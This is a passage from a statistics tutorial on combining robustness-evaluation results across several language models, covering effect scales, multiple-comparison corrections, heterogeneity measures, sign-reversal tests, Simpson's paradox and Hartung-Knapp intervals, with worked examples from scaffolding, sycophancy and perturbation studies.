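Most of the main scenarios have a clear-cut answer, so a story may have little effect on the decision. Chun and Elkins also tried three ambiguous scenarios. In one, the model had to judge whether a student had made "substantial progress", and the effect was +8.2 points (−1.5 to +17.9). This estimate is too imprecise to establish an effect, but it shows why a null result on easy decisions may not extend to hard ones.

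A follow-up with five immigration scenarios gives the clearest reason to look at each model separately. The pooled effect was +0.8 points (+0.4 to +1.1), again well within the margin, but Llama-3-8B's effect was +6.1 (+3.2 to +8.7), with the whole interval outside the margin. Because nearly all the responses were valid, the models have roughly equal weight, so Llama-3-8B alone contributes almost all of the pooled effect. It also did worse than most on the positive control, so it may have had trouble with the immigration rules as well as with the stories.

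### Points, odds and ratios

Before combining effects, the evaluator has to choose a scale for measuring them, because two models can show the same effect on one scale and different effects on another. If one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% and another's falls from 55% to 50%, both lose 5 percentage points. But the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fall by 53% for the stronger model, from 19 to 9, and by 18% for the weaker one, from 1.22 to 1. The weaker model's accuracy would have to fall from 55% to about 37% for its odds to drop by 53% too.

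In the scaffolding data, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by about 15 percentage points for both Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Opus had the higher baseline, so its odds of a safe answer fell more, by 60% compared with 48% for DeepSeek. Opus's unsafe answers roughly doubled, while DeepSeek's rose by half.

Changing the scale can reverse the sign of an average effect, even though it cannot reverse the sign of any one model's effect. If one model falls from 98% to 94% and another rises from 50% to 56%, the average effect is +1 percentage point. In log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), the changes are −1.14 and +0.24, so the average is −0.45. An evaluator who reported only the average could describe the perturbation as mildly helpful or clearly harmful, depending on the scale.

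Percentage points are usually better for someone deploying a model, because they give the number of extra errors per hundred answers. Odds can be more useful for comparing models with very different baselines, although they don't give a usable comparison when a score is exactly 0% or 100%. Reporting each baseline next to its effect lets readers convert between the two.

Intervals from different analyses can also be on different scales, which is easy to miss. Chun and Elkins fitted two further statistical models to their data and compared the resulting intervals, ±5% and ±0.4%, attributing the wider one to variation between models. But the ±5% is in log odds, while the ±0.4% is a difference in proportions. At their overall approval rate, 0.05 in log odds is a little over 1 percentage point, so much of the apparent gap comes from the units.

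Ratios cause more serious trouble when the denominator is close to zero. Restoring the answer options in map-reduce recovered 40 of the 61 safe answers that DeepSeek had lost, or 66%. If another model lost only one answer under map-reduce and then lost four more after the repair, its recovery would be −400%. The average of the two would be −167%, which would make the repair look very harmful. Adding up the two models' answers before dividing gives a net recovery of 36 out of 62, or 58%.

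In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of four open-weight models to change how much risk the models took or said they would take. They then removed part of each alteration and calculated what fraction of the original effect remained.

For alterations based on descriptions of risk-taking people, simple averages of these fractions were −0.06 and −0.74, which would mean that the effect vanished in one analysis and reversed in the other. Averages that gave less weight to imprecise estimates were +0.71 and +0.38, meaning that a good part of the effect remained. The simple averages included fractions of −3.88, −8.85 and −12.54, all from cases where the original effect was close to zero.

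For their main figure, Kocielnik and colleagues excluded the 70 of 600 cases in which the original effect was no larger than the effect of random alterations. They also published the fractions for each model separately, because a wide pooled interval could mean either that there was no effect or that the models disagreed.

Their exclusion rule makes sense for a ratio, which means little if there was no effect to begin with. Applying it to ordinary effects in a robustness evaluation would be a mistake, because dropping the models that barely changed would make the perturbation look more harmful, or more helpful, than it was.

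### Testing many models separately

One objection to analysing each model separately is that running more tests raises the chance of a false finding. If eight models are perfectly robust and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding (the family-wise error rate) is about 34%, assuming the tests are independent.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's correction applies the same threshold to the strongest result, then relaxes it step by step for the others. With eight tests, the Bonferroni threshold is a p-value of 0.006. Mistral-7B's effect in the emotional-story study has a p-value of about 0.01, judging from its interval, so it would not pass even if no data were missing.

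Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs for a difference in score. Over 2,000 repetitions, the family-wise error rate was 0.192 without a correction and 0.042 with Bonferroni. Six independent tests without a correction would have given about 0.265. The simulated rate was lower because some pairs share a model, so their errors tend to occur together.

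He then compared six real models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were statistically significant without a correction, but only three remained significant after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. One of those three was borderline, because a different, equally defensible analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

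These figures come from testing which model scores higher. A robustness evaluation usually tests whether each model's own score changed, and two models with very different scores can have the same effect. Comparing every pair of six models takes 15 tests, but testing each model's own effect takes only six, so the problem is smaller but doesn't disappear. It grows again if the evaluator tries several perturbations. With three scaffolds, the scaffolding study has 18 model-level effects, even before the results are split by benchmark.

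Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A developer who planned from the start to test one model doesn't need to correct for the others. An evaluator who tests eight models and then highlights the one with the largest effect needs a correction and should report all eight results. Partial pooling can also pull noisy, extreme estimates toward the average. A single pooled test avoids the multiple-comparisons problem, but it can't show which models changed.

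A correction doesn't prevent another common mistake, which is to treat "significant in model A but not in model B" as evidence that A and B differ. Suppose A's effect is −8 points and B's is −5, each with a standard error of 3.3. A's interval excludes zero and B's includes it. But the effects differ by only 3 points, and if their errors are unrelated, the standard error of that difference is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7. The interval for A's effect minus B's runs from about −12 to +6, so the data are consistent with a larger drop in B than in A.

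The same is true of two models in the emotional-story study. Mistral-7B's effect of −2.6 is significant before correction, and Claude Haiku 4.5's effect of −0.2 is not. The difference between them is −2.4 points, but its interval of roughly −5.0 to +0.2 includes zero, so even this contrast is inconclusive. To claim that two models respond differently, the evaluator has to test the difference between their effects.

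## When models respond differently or in opposite directions

With six models, testing each pair for a difference is unwieldy, so a single measure of how much the effects vary across models is more practical. Heterogeneity means real differences between models' effects, beyond measurement noise. Even if a perturbation lowers every model's score by exactly 2 points, the six observed effects will differ because of chance error.

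Sometimes the effects differ only in size. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras ran his six models through a chain of calls that told them, with increasing force, to check their answers for bias. On 300 BBQ questions, the most forceful version lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The average loss of nearly 10 points is a poor estimate for either of these models, but the claim that forceful bias checks lower BBQ accuracy was correct for all six.

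In a sign reversal, the perturbation harms some models and helps others, so no single statement about its direction is correct for all of them. Making the same change to every model would therefore be a mistake for some. Unlike a difference in effect size, a sign reversal holds on any measurement scale.

### Opposite changes on the same questions

The clearest sign reversal in the scaffolding study is on the sycophancy benchmark. The table gives each model's share of non-sycophantic answers with direct calls, then each scaffold's effect on that share. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because of the mislabelled answers.

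| Model | Direct calls, % | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | −0.9 | +3.0 | +3.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | −1.8 | +1.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | +6.8 | +2.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | −2.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | −0.2 | +4.6 | +18.8 |
| All five, pooled | 33.8 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.4 |

Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same sycophancy questions. The pooled change was +0.4 points and not statistically significant. An evaluator who saw only the pooled result would probably conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

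Map-reduce also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models, from 38 points with direct calls to 16. Opus dropped from first place to third.

To look for an explanation, Gringras checked whether the sub-questions each model wrote when it split up the task repeated the user's political leaning, values or stated opinions. When Opus's sub-questions left these details out, 46.0% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, close to its score with direct calls. When they included the details, 18.7% were. Llama 4 scored 12.4% with the details and 35.8% without them, far above its 11.0% with direct calls. Opus repeated the details on about half the questions and Llama 4 on about a quarter.

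The same process could therefore have pushed the two models in opposite directions, but the evidence is weak. The models' own output determined how the questions were grouped, so the groups may differ in other ways. Across the five models, those that repeated the details more often tended to have worse changes in sycophancy, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The paper's p-value of 0.037 comes from an approximation that is unreliable for five models, and counting all possible orderings gives 0.083.

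### Measuring heterogeneity

Cochran's Q compares the spread of the observed effects with the spread that chance error alone would produce. Model j has effect d_j and standard error s_j, and its weight is w_j = 1/s_j², so precise estimates count for more. If d̄ is the weighted average effect, then

Q = Σ w_j (d_j − d̄)²

If all J models have the same true effect, Q averages about J − 1. A much larger value is evidence that the true effects differ. For the invented models A, B and C, whose effects were −8, −1 and +3, Q is 9.5 (p ≈ 0.009), compared with an expected 2.

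Q measures the strength of the evidence that the models differ, but not how far apart they are. To measure the spread, the evaluator needs τ, which was about 5 points for these three models. The subtraction used to calculate it assumes equal standard errors, but there are similar formulas for unequal ones. Because τ is in percentage points, the evaluator can compare it directly with an equivalence margin.

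A third measure, I², estimates the share of the observed variation that comes from real differences:

I² = (Q − (J − 1)) / Q

If the result is negative, I² is set to zero. For models A, B and C, I² is 79%, the same as the share of each model's distance from the average that remained after partial pooling. With equal standard errors, both equal τ² / (τ² + s²).

I² depends on the number of items as well as on how much the models differ, though people often read it as the amount of heterogeneity. Adding items reduces the standard error s but doesn't change the between-model spread τ, so I² rises even though the models differ no more than before. The next table assumes a standard error of 1.2 points with 2,600 items.

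| Items per model | Standard error | I² if τ = 0.5 | I² if τ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 3.8 | 2% | 29% |
| 2,600 | 1.2 | 15% | 80% |
| 26,000 | 0.4 | 63% | 98% |

A spread across models (τ) of half a point hardly matters in practice, but with 26,000 items it gives an I² that many readers would call high. With 260 items, a spread almost five times as large gives an I² that looks low. Evaluators should therefore report τ before I².

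For the scaffolding study, each model's published scores and number of answers give approximate values. Because this calculation ignores the pairing of answers, the standard errors are probably too large and Q too small.

| Scaffold | Pooled effect | Q (5 expected) | τ | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | 14 | 1.6 | 65% |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 | 27 | 2.4 | 81% |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | 198 | 7.4 | 97% |

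ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold have the same pooled effect to one decimal place, but the multi-agent scaffold's effect varies more across models. On the sycophancy questions alone, Q is about 88 for map-reduce, compared with the 4 expected if all five models shared the same effect. For the multi-agent scaffold, Q is about 2, so the models' results are consistent with a shared effect, and the pooled +2.1 is a reasonable summary.

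An evaluator who has the individual answers can use an interaction test instead. Gringras fitted a regression that predicts whether an answer is safe from the model, the scaffold and the benchmark. He then added terms that let each scaffold's effect differ between models, and used a Wald test to check whether those terms were all zero. The test statistic was 493.2 with 15 degrees of freedom (p < 10⁻⁹⁴), where about 15 would be expected if every model responded alike. Without Opus it was 314.9 with 12 degrees of freedom, so the other models also differ from one another.

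This test works in log odds, so it can find a difference between models with different baselines even if they all lose the same number of points. Gemini's missing benchmark may also have contributed to the result, because a scaffold's overall effect depends on which benchmarks a model was tested on. The sycophancy data don't have this second problem, because all five models were tested on the same benchmark. The test statistic there was 183.9 with 12 degrees of freedom. Neither result shows which models differ, by how much, or in which direction.

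### Equivalence on average

The multi-agent scaffold passed its equivalence test even though three of the six models have estimates outside the ±2 point margin. The test applies only to the average effect across models, so a scaffold with effects of −10 and +10 points on two models would also pass, given enough items.

To claim equivalence for each model, the evaluator has to check its 90% interval against the margin. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, only Gemini's interval falls inside the margin. The intervals for DeepSeek and Opus extend beyond it. Those for GPT-5.2, Mistral and Llama 4 exclude zero but overlap the edge of the margin, so these models' scores probably changed, by an amount that may or may not be negligible.

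The multi-agent τ of 2.4 points is also larger than the margin. If the true effects of similar models were normally distributed around −0.8 with that standard deviation, about four in ten would fall outside ±2. This estimate is very rough because six models are too few to estimate τ precisely.

It is less certain that models respond differently to ReAct on the sycophancy questions. Gringras found the pooled effect of +0.3 points equivalent to zero, but DeepSeek gained 6.8 points while the other four models lost between 0.2 and 2.2. DeepSeek's 95% interval runs from about +1 to +13. Q is about 6, and it would be expected to be 4 if the true effect were the same for every model, so chance could explain the difference between them. ReAct could still have a large effect on DeepSeek despite the pooled result, but DeepSeek's own data don't firmly establish one.

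Showing equivalence for a single model takes many items. If the model's true effect is exactly zero, an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a ±2-point margin requires a standard error of about 0.7 points. For a model like GPT-5.2, that would take roughly 9,000 items without pairing, and fewer with pairing.

### Testing for a sign reversal

If a perturbation has no effect on two models, their estimated effects will still have opposite signs about half the time by chance, so opposite signs alone do not establish that the perturbation affects them in opposite directions. In *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*, Gail and Simon (1985) developed a test for the same problem in medicine, where a treatment might help some groups of patients and harm others.

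Their test starts by assuming that no two models have true effects with opposite signs. It then adds up the evidence on each side:

Q₊ = Σ d_j² / s_j² over models with positive effects

Q₋ = Σ d_j² / s_j² over models with negative effects

The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, so strong evidence of harm to four models can't make up for weak evidence of benefit to the other two. At the 5% level, the threshold is 6.50 for five models and 7.48 for six.

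Across all benchmarks, map-reduce had negative effects on four models and small positive effects on Llama 4 (+0.9 points) and Gemini (+0.8 points). If we ignore the pairing, the standard errors of these two positive effects are about 1.3 and 0.9 points. Q₋ is about 370, but Q₊ is 1.2, far below the threshold. The data are consistent with map-reduce harming four models and having no effect, or a slightly negative one, on the other two.

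Pairing would shrink those standard errors, but probably not enough to change the result. Llama 4's +0.9 is the net effect of 94 more safe answers on sycophancy, about 45 more on the refusal benchmark, and about 115 fewer on BBQ and TruthfulQA. At least 254 of its answers therefore changed, so its standard error is at least 0.6. By the same reasoning, Gemini's is at least 0.4. Even with these minimum values, Q₊ would be only about 6.

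By contrast, the test establishes a sign reversal in the sycophancy scores under map-reduce. Q₊ is about 59, nearly all from Llama 4, and Q₋ is about 32, nearly all from Opus. Both are far above the critical value of 6.50. Choosing this benchmark after seeing all 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark makes a false alarm more likely, but not nearly enough to explain sums this large.

Unreadable answers are a more serious concern. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 0.3% for direct calls, and Gringras counted them as unsafe. There were about 120 unreadable map-reduce answers across three benchmarks, more than the 84 answers that make up Opus's whole drop on sycophancy. If they were spread evenly, leaving them out would reduce the drop to about 15 points, and the reversal would remain clear. At the extreme, if all of them came from the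 sycophancy questions, the drop would shrink to 6.5 points and Q₋ to about 5.7, just below the threshold.

The multi-agent scaffold provides some evidence of a reversal across all benchmarks. Llama 4's gain brings Q₊ to about 9, and Q₋ is about 21. This result is significant at the 5% level, but it wouldn't survive a Bonferroni correction for testing three scaffolds. The evidence of a reversal is therefore stronger for this scaffold, whose average effect is negligible, than for the one with the large average effect.

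### Evidence from other studies

Whether models respond alike depends partly on the perturbation. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on questions altered in ways that should not change the correct answer. For each type of perturbation, the study recorded the largest drop in accuracy and averaged it over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

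| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding around the prompt | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, so an average of about 8 is a fair summary. An average would be a poor summary for padding (adding spaces, quotation marks or new lines before and after the prompt), which barely affected GPT-5 but lowered the smallest Llama's score by more than 21 points. These figures are worst cases within each group of perturbations, so they exaggerate the typical drop and can hide gains. Romanou and colleagues report that paraphrasing occasionally improved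 the open-weight models' scores.

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models before and after each perturbation, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. This suggests heterogeneity, because the ranking would stay the same if a perturbation changed every model's score by the same number of points. But chance error can also swap two closely matched models, and the study used only one run per condition, so the 63% figure is not an estimate of how often perturbations truly affect models differently. Some perturbations reordered the models more than others. Without example questions in the prompt, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or new lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation.

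The multilingual study *DEPART* is weaker evidence of opposite effects than its wording implies. It says that models' differing responses to tokenizer fertility cancel "out to zero" when averaged, but on reasoning tasks the average slope was −5.1 points per standard deviation of fertility (90% interval −11.2 to +0.7). The models' individual slopes had a standard deviation of 5.8 points around that average, so about four in five would be negative if they were normally distributed. The spread is still large, accounting for 12.1% of the variation in reasoning scores, but most of it may be in the size of the effect rather than its direction. Fertility is also a property of a model's tokenizer in a given language, not an applied perturbation.

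### Changes that cancel within one model

Effects also cancel within a single model when a perturbation corrects some answers and makes others wrong. In the scaffolding study's control test of factual knowledge about AI, map-reduce changed whether an answer was correct in 30.9% of comparisons, but the pooled effect was only −0.8 points.

Romanou and colleagues measure this instability with a brittleness score. For each item, they look at whether the model's answer is correct under each version of the prompt, then split the total variance in correctness into two parts:

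total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The brittleness score is the within-item variance divided by the total variance. Suppose two models score 80% on each of five versions of a benchmark, so every perturbation has an average effect of zero. The first model always fails the same fifth of the items, which gives a brittleness score of 0. The second fails a different fifth in each version, so that every item fails exactly once, which gives a score of 1. Rewording a question won't change the first model's result, but may well change the second's.

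The score was around one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat the within-item part as an upper limit on the influence of prompts, because sampling alone can flip answers.

If a perturbation only adds unsystematic noise, it will break about as many answers as it fixes in every model. The models' effects will then be close to zero, Q will be near its expected value, and pooling will do little harm to the estimated effect. In the gentlest version of the bias-check experiment, for example, the six effects on BBQ ranged from −3.4 to +1.0 points, and Q was about 3, compared with an expected value of 5.

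A perturbation can act like noise on one benchmark but not on another. When the gentlest version included an instruction to check for misconceptions on TruthfulQA, the effects on five models were between −4.4 and zero points, but Llama 4 gained 10.3. In the factual control test, the pooled effect of map-reduce was close to zero, but Opus gained 10.8 points. Evaluators should therefore check each benchmark separately for heterogeneity across models before treating a perturbation as noise.

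### Merged counts and unequal weights

Pooling can also go wrong when all the models respond the same way, if the evaluator merges raw counts and the models contribute different numbers of answers to each condition.

| | Clean | Perturbed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | −2.0 |
| Model B | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | −2.0 |
| Merged | 590 of 1,100 (53.6%) | 928 of 1,100 (84.4%) | +30.7 |

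Each model loses 2 points, but the merged score rises by more than 30. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are merged. Model A is much stronger and supplies most of the perturbed answers, while model B supplies most of the clean ones, so the merged figures mainly compare model A with model B. Q would not reveal the problem because the change in percentage points is the same for both models.

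An evaluator can easily produce such data by accident. They might run model A ten times with the perturbation but only once without it, then run out of budget and do the opposite for model B. They might reuse an old baseline that covers fewer models. Or the perturbation might make prompts longer, so that a weak model often times out and its failures are missing from the perturbed results.

Much smaller imbalances can reverse a small effect. In the scaffolding study, Llama 4 gave non-sycophantic answers to only 54 of 500 questions under ReAct. If those 500 answers had been missing and the other data unchanged, ReAct's pooled effect would have been about +1.4 points instead of −0.8. Gringras did lose a whole benchmark for Gemini, but he excluded it from all four conditions, which kept the comparison between conditions fair.

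Evaluators can avoid the paradox by calculating each model's effect from items it answered in both conditions, then averaging the effects. For models A and B, the average effect is −2 points whatever weights the evaluator chooses. The same applies to benchmarks within a model, because extra perturbed answers from an easy benchmark can hide a loss on every benchmark.

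## What a small set of related models can support

For a claim about models in general, the variance of the average effect of k independent models is

(τ² + s²) / k

where τ is the between-model standard deviation and s is each model's standard error. More questions reduce only s, so thousands of answers from six models are still only six observations.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against pseudoreplication, which means analysing individual responses as if each came from a separate participant. In a comparison of several models, the unit of analysis is the model, however many responses each one gives.

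### The scaffolding results with models as the unit

The six map-reduce effects in Gringras's study have a mean of −7.0 points and a standard deviation of 7.2, so the standard error of the mean is 7.2/√6, or about 3.0. With six observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from −14.6 to +0.6, about nine times as wide as the published one.

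The same calculation for all three scaffolds gives:

| Scaffold | Mean | Standard deviation | Published 95% interval | 95% interval for the average over models in general | 95% interval for one new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | 2.1 | −1.2 to −0.2 | −2.9 to +1.4 | −6.5 to +5.0 |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 | 2.9 | −1.5 to −0.2 | −3.9 to +2.3 | −9.0 to +7.3 |
| Map-reduce | −7.0 | 7.2 | −8.1 to −6.4 | −14.6 to +0.6 | −27.1 to +13.1 |

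The published intervals are correct for a claim about these six models. The wider intervals are for the average over a population of models from which these six are a random sample. The wider interval for map-reduce includes zero, which means six models are too few to rule out an average near zero in that population. It is not evidence that map-reduce is harmless. The best estimate is still a loss of 7 points, and the losses of DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.6 are as well established as before.

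Adding more questions would barely narrow the interval. With about 2,600 questions per model, s is roughly 1.2 points, so measurement error accounts for about 3% of the variance in the observed map-reduce effects. Even with unlimited questions, the interval would run from −14.5 to +0.5.

Spreading the same number of answers over more models would make the estimate of the mean effect much more precise. If the evaluator gave 30 independent models 520 questions each, and their effects varied as much as those of these six, the interval would extend about 2.9 points either side of the mean instead of 7.6. But each model's own standard error would rise from 1.2 to 2.7 points, so this design would be worse for anyone who wants to know about one particular model.

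Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in rankings of AI agents. They analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably the scores rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise this reliability by at most 0.097, because each benchmark covered only a few scaffolds and adding tasks doesn't add scaffolds. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are about rankings and don't show how many models an evaluator needs, but in both cases extra data reduce only the uncertainty that comes from whatever is being sampled more.

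#### Equivalence for models in general

The multi-agent and ReAct scaffolds both passed their equivalence tests with a margin of ±2 points, which establishes that their average effect on the six models is negligible. When models are the unit of analysis, the 90% interval is −3.2 to +1.6 for multi-agent and −2.4 to +0.9 for ReAct. Both intervals extend below −2, so the study doesn't establish a negligible average effect on models in general. If the mean and standard deviation for the multi-agent scaffold stayed the same, it would take 19 independent models to bring its interval inside the margin.

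The sycophancy result under map-reduce changes even more because the models' effects differed so much. The 95% interval for the average effect across models in general is −15.5 to +16.5.

#### One new model

A developer who wants to use map-reduce with an untested model needs an interval for that model's effect, which is

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's departure from the average, and the 1/k accounts for the uncertainty in the average. For map-reduce, the formula gives an interval of −27 to +13, so the six results rule out little about a seventh model. Testing more models would narrow the interval for the average towards a single value, but the interval for a new model would stop narrowing at about 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average, because models would still differ.

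#### What these intervals assume

All of these calculations treat the models as a random sample, although Gringras chose them to cover a range of developers. The calculations also assume that effects are roughly normally distributed. The six map-reduce effects fall into three pairs, near −15, −6.5 and +1. That doesn't look much like a normal distribution, but six values are too few to tell. The interval for a new model depends more heavily on this assumption than the interval for the average does. The upper end of the new-model interval is impossible for some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 89.6% with direct calls and so could not have gained 13 points.

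An evaluator can avoid assuming a normal distribution by using the range of the observed effects. If the new model is exchangeable with the six tested ones, its effect is equally likely to take any of the seven places in the ranking, so it has a 5/7 (71%) chance of falling within that range. For map-reduce, the range is −15.5 to +0.9. A 95% chance would require 39 tested models.

Gemini's effect covers three benchmarks instead of four, so it may not belong in the same average. Without it, the mean is −8.5 and the interval runs from −17.1 to 0.0. Leaving out Llama 4 instead gives an interval of −17.1 to −0.1, and leaving out Opus gives −13.5 to +2.9. Dropping a single model can change whether the interval includes zero, so an evaluator shouldn't draw a strong conclusion from whether it does.

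### Estimating the spread from a few models

The standard deviation in these calculations is only an estimate. For map-reduce it is 7.2 points, but if the effects are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 17.8. With three models, the interval would run from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Gringras's estimate of the reliability of a single composite safety score was similarly imprecise, at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

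Medical researchers often have the same difficulty when they combine the results of a few studies in a meta-analysis. Studies take the place of models, and τ is the spread of the studies' true effects. The conventional method weights the studies using an estimate of τ, then treats that estimate as the true value. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* points out that this can lead to wrong conclusions because the estimate is often imprecise. According to a tutorial, *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, the common DerSimonian–Laird version also tends to underestimate τ with fewer than about ten studies, which makes the intervals too narrow.

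#### The Hartung–Knapp correction

The Hartung–Knapp correction starts from the same weighted average as the conventional method:

w_j = 1 / (s_j² + τ̂²)

μ̂ = Σ w_j d_j / Σ w_j

Here d_j and s_j are model j's effect and standard error, as before, and τ̂ is the estimate of τ. The conventional standard error is √(1 / Σ w_j), and the conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of μ̂. Hartung and Knapp's method makes two changes. It multiplies the squared standard error by

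q = Σ w_j (d_j − μ̂)² / (k − 1)

and it replaces 1.96 with the multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor q compares how much the effects actually vary with how much they should vary according to the weights. If τ̂ is too small, q is above 1 and widens the interval.

When every model has the same standard error, τ̂ cancels out. The corrected standard error is then the standard deviation of the observed effects divided by √k, so the intervals in the table of scaffolds are Hartung–Knapp intervals for equally precise models. For map-reduce, using 1.96 instead of the t critical value would have given an interval of −12.8 to −1.2, which excludes zero.

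The correction can also make the interval too narrow. Suppose three models have effects of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, each with a standard error of 1.2. By chance, the effects agree far more closely than their standard errors would suggest. The plain Hartung–Knapp interval is −2.2 to −1.8, which is too narrow for standard errors this large. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification for random-effects meta-analysis* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) examines a modified version that prevents such results by replacing q with 1 whenever q is below 1. In this example, the modified interval is −5.0 to +1.0.

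IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, report that the Hartung-Knapp correction considerably outperforms the DerSimonian–Laird method, which often has the wrong false-alarm rate. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, are more cautious. They consider the correction a suitable replacement for the conventional method, but recommend also reporting conventional results as a check. The choice of method matters less in robustness evaluations than in medicine, because an evaluator with thousands of answers per model knows each model's effect quite precisely. Most of the uncertainty comes from having so few models, which a different method can't remove.

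#### Pooling tasks while keeping models apart

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) used the modified correction in a robustness evaluation of three models, Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. These models return a choice or a score with probabilities instead of writing text. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two responses was more helpful, and which of two summaries was better. Agrawal and Mamidi kept the texts the same but changed their order, their labels and the claims attached to them. They pooled each model's effects across the three tasks but did not pool across models.

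Switching a text's label from A to B changed the probability that Jev would choose it by +3.9 points for jokes, −1.6 for responses and −0.5 for summaries. Each estimate comes from 1,500 pairs and is precise to about 0.2 points. The pooled effect is +0.6 points, but its interval is wide, from −6.6 to +7.7, because three tasks with effects in different directions provide little evidence about a fourth.

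The interval can be very wide even when the effect has the same direction on every task. Jev was less likely to choose a text in first position on all three tasks, by 2.3, 2.3 and 6.1 points, and each effect was clear on its own, but the pooled interval runs from −9.0 to +2.0. With three observations the t multiplier is 4.30, so the effects have to be very similar for the interval to exclude zero. The effects of reader endorsements were. Telling Jev that 80% rather than 20% of earlier readers had preferred a text raised its probability of choosing that text by 12.7 to 13.7 points, depending on the task. The pooled effect was +13.4, with an interval of +12.0 to +14.7, and it was the only pooled effect that remained significant after Agrawal and Mamidi's correction for multiple tests.

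Pooling the three models would have hidden some useful results. For jokes, the endorsement raised the probability by 13.5 points for Jev, 4.8 for Clef Flash and 27.8 for Perplexity Decider. Each model's interval excludes zero by a wide margin. Treating the three as a sample of models gives an average of +15.4 and an interval of −13.5 to +44.2, which could wrongly suggest that the evidence is weak. It is more useful to report that the endorsement clearly raised the probability for all three models, by 5 to 28 points.

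### Is there a minimum number of models?

Lin recommends treating results from very few models, "e.g., fewer than five independent models", as essentially descriptive. Researchers can still report these results, but Lin advises them to flag any statistical inference as highly tentative and not to generalise beyond the models they tested. Lin also suggests having about 20 or more language models before fitting a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between them along with its other parameters. These figures come from research on groups of human participants, and Lin applies them to language models by analogy.

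It isn't obvious that five should be the limit. The next table shows how uncertainty changes with the number of models, assuming independent, normally distributed and equally precise effects. The widths are multiples of the standard deviation of the observed effects. The last column gives the false-alarm rate for an evaluator who intends a rate of 5% but uses 1.96 instead of the t multiplier.

| Models | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for one new model | False alarms with 1.96 |
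|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±9.0 | ±15.6 | 30% |
| 3 | ±2.5 | ±5.0 | 19% |
| 5 | ±1.2 | ±3.0 | 12% |
| 6 | ±1.0 | ±2.8 | 11% |
| 10 | ±0.7 | ±2.4 | 8% |
| 20 | ±0.5 | ±2.1 | 6% |

Going from two models to three brings an enormous improvement, and the gains after that are gradual, with no special change at five. Under these assumptions, a t interval has the right false-alarm rate even with two models, though it is too wide to be much use. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* reports that the Hartung–Knapp method consistently kept the intended false-alarm rate in simulations, which is another reason not to set a strict cut-off. Lin, citing McNeish and Stapleton, agrees that no single number separates safe from unsafe inference.

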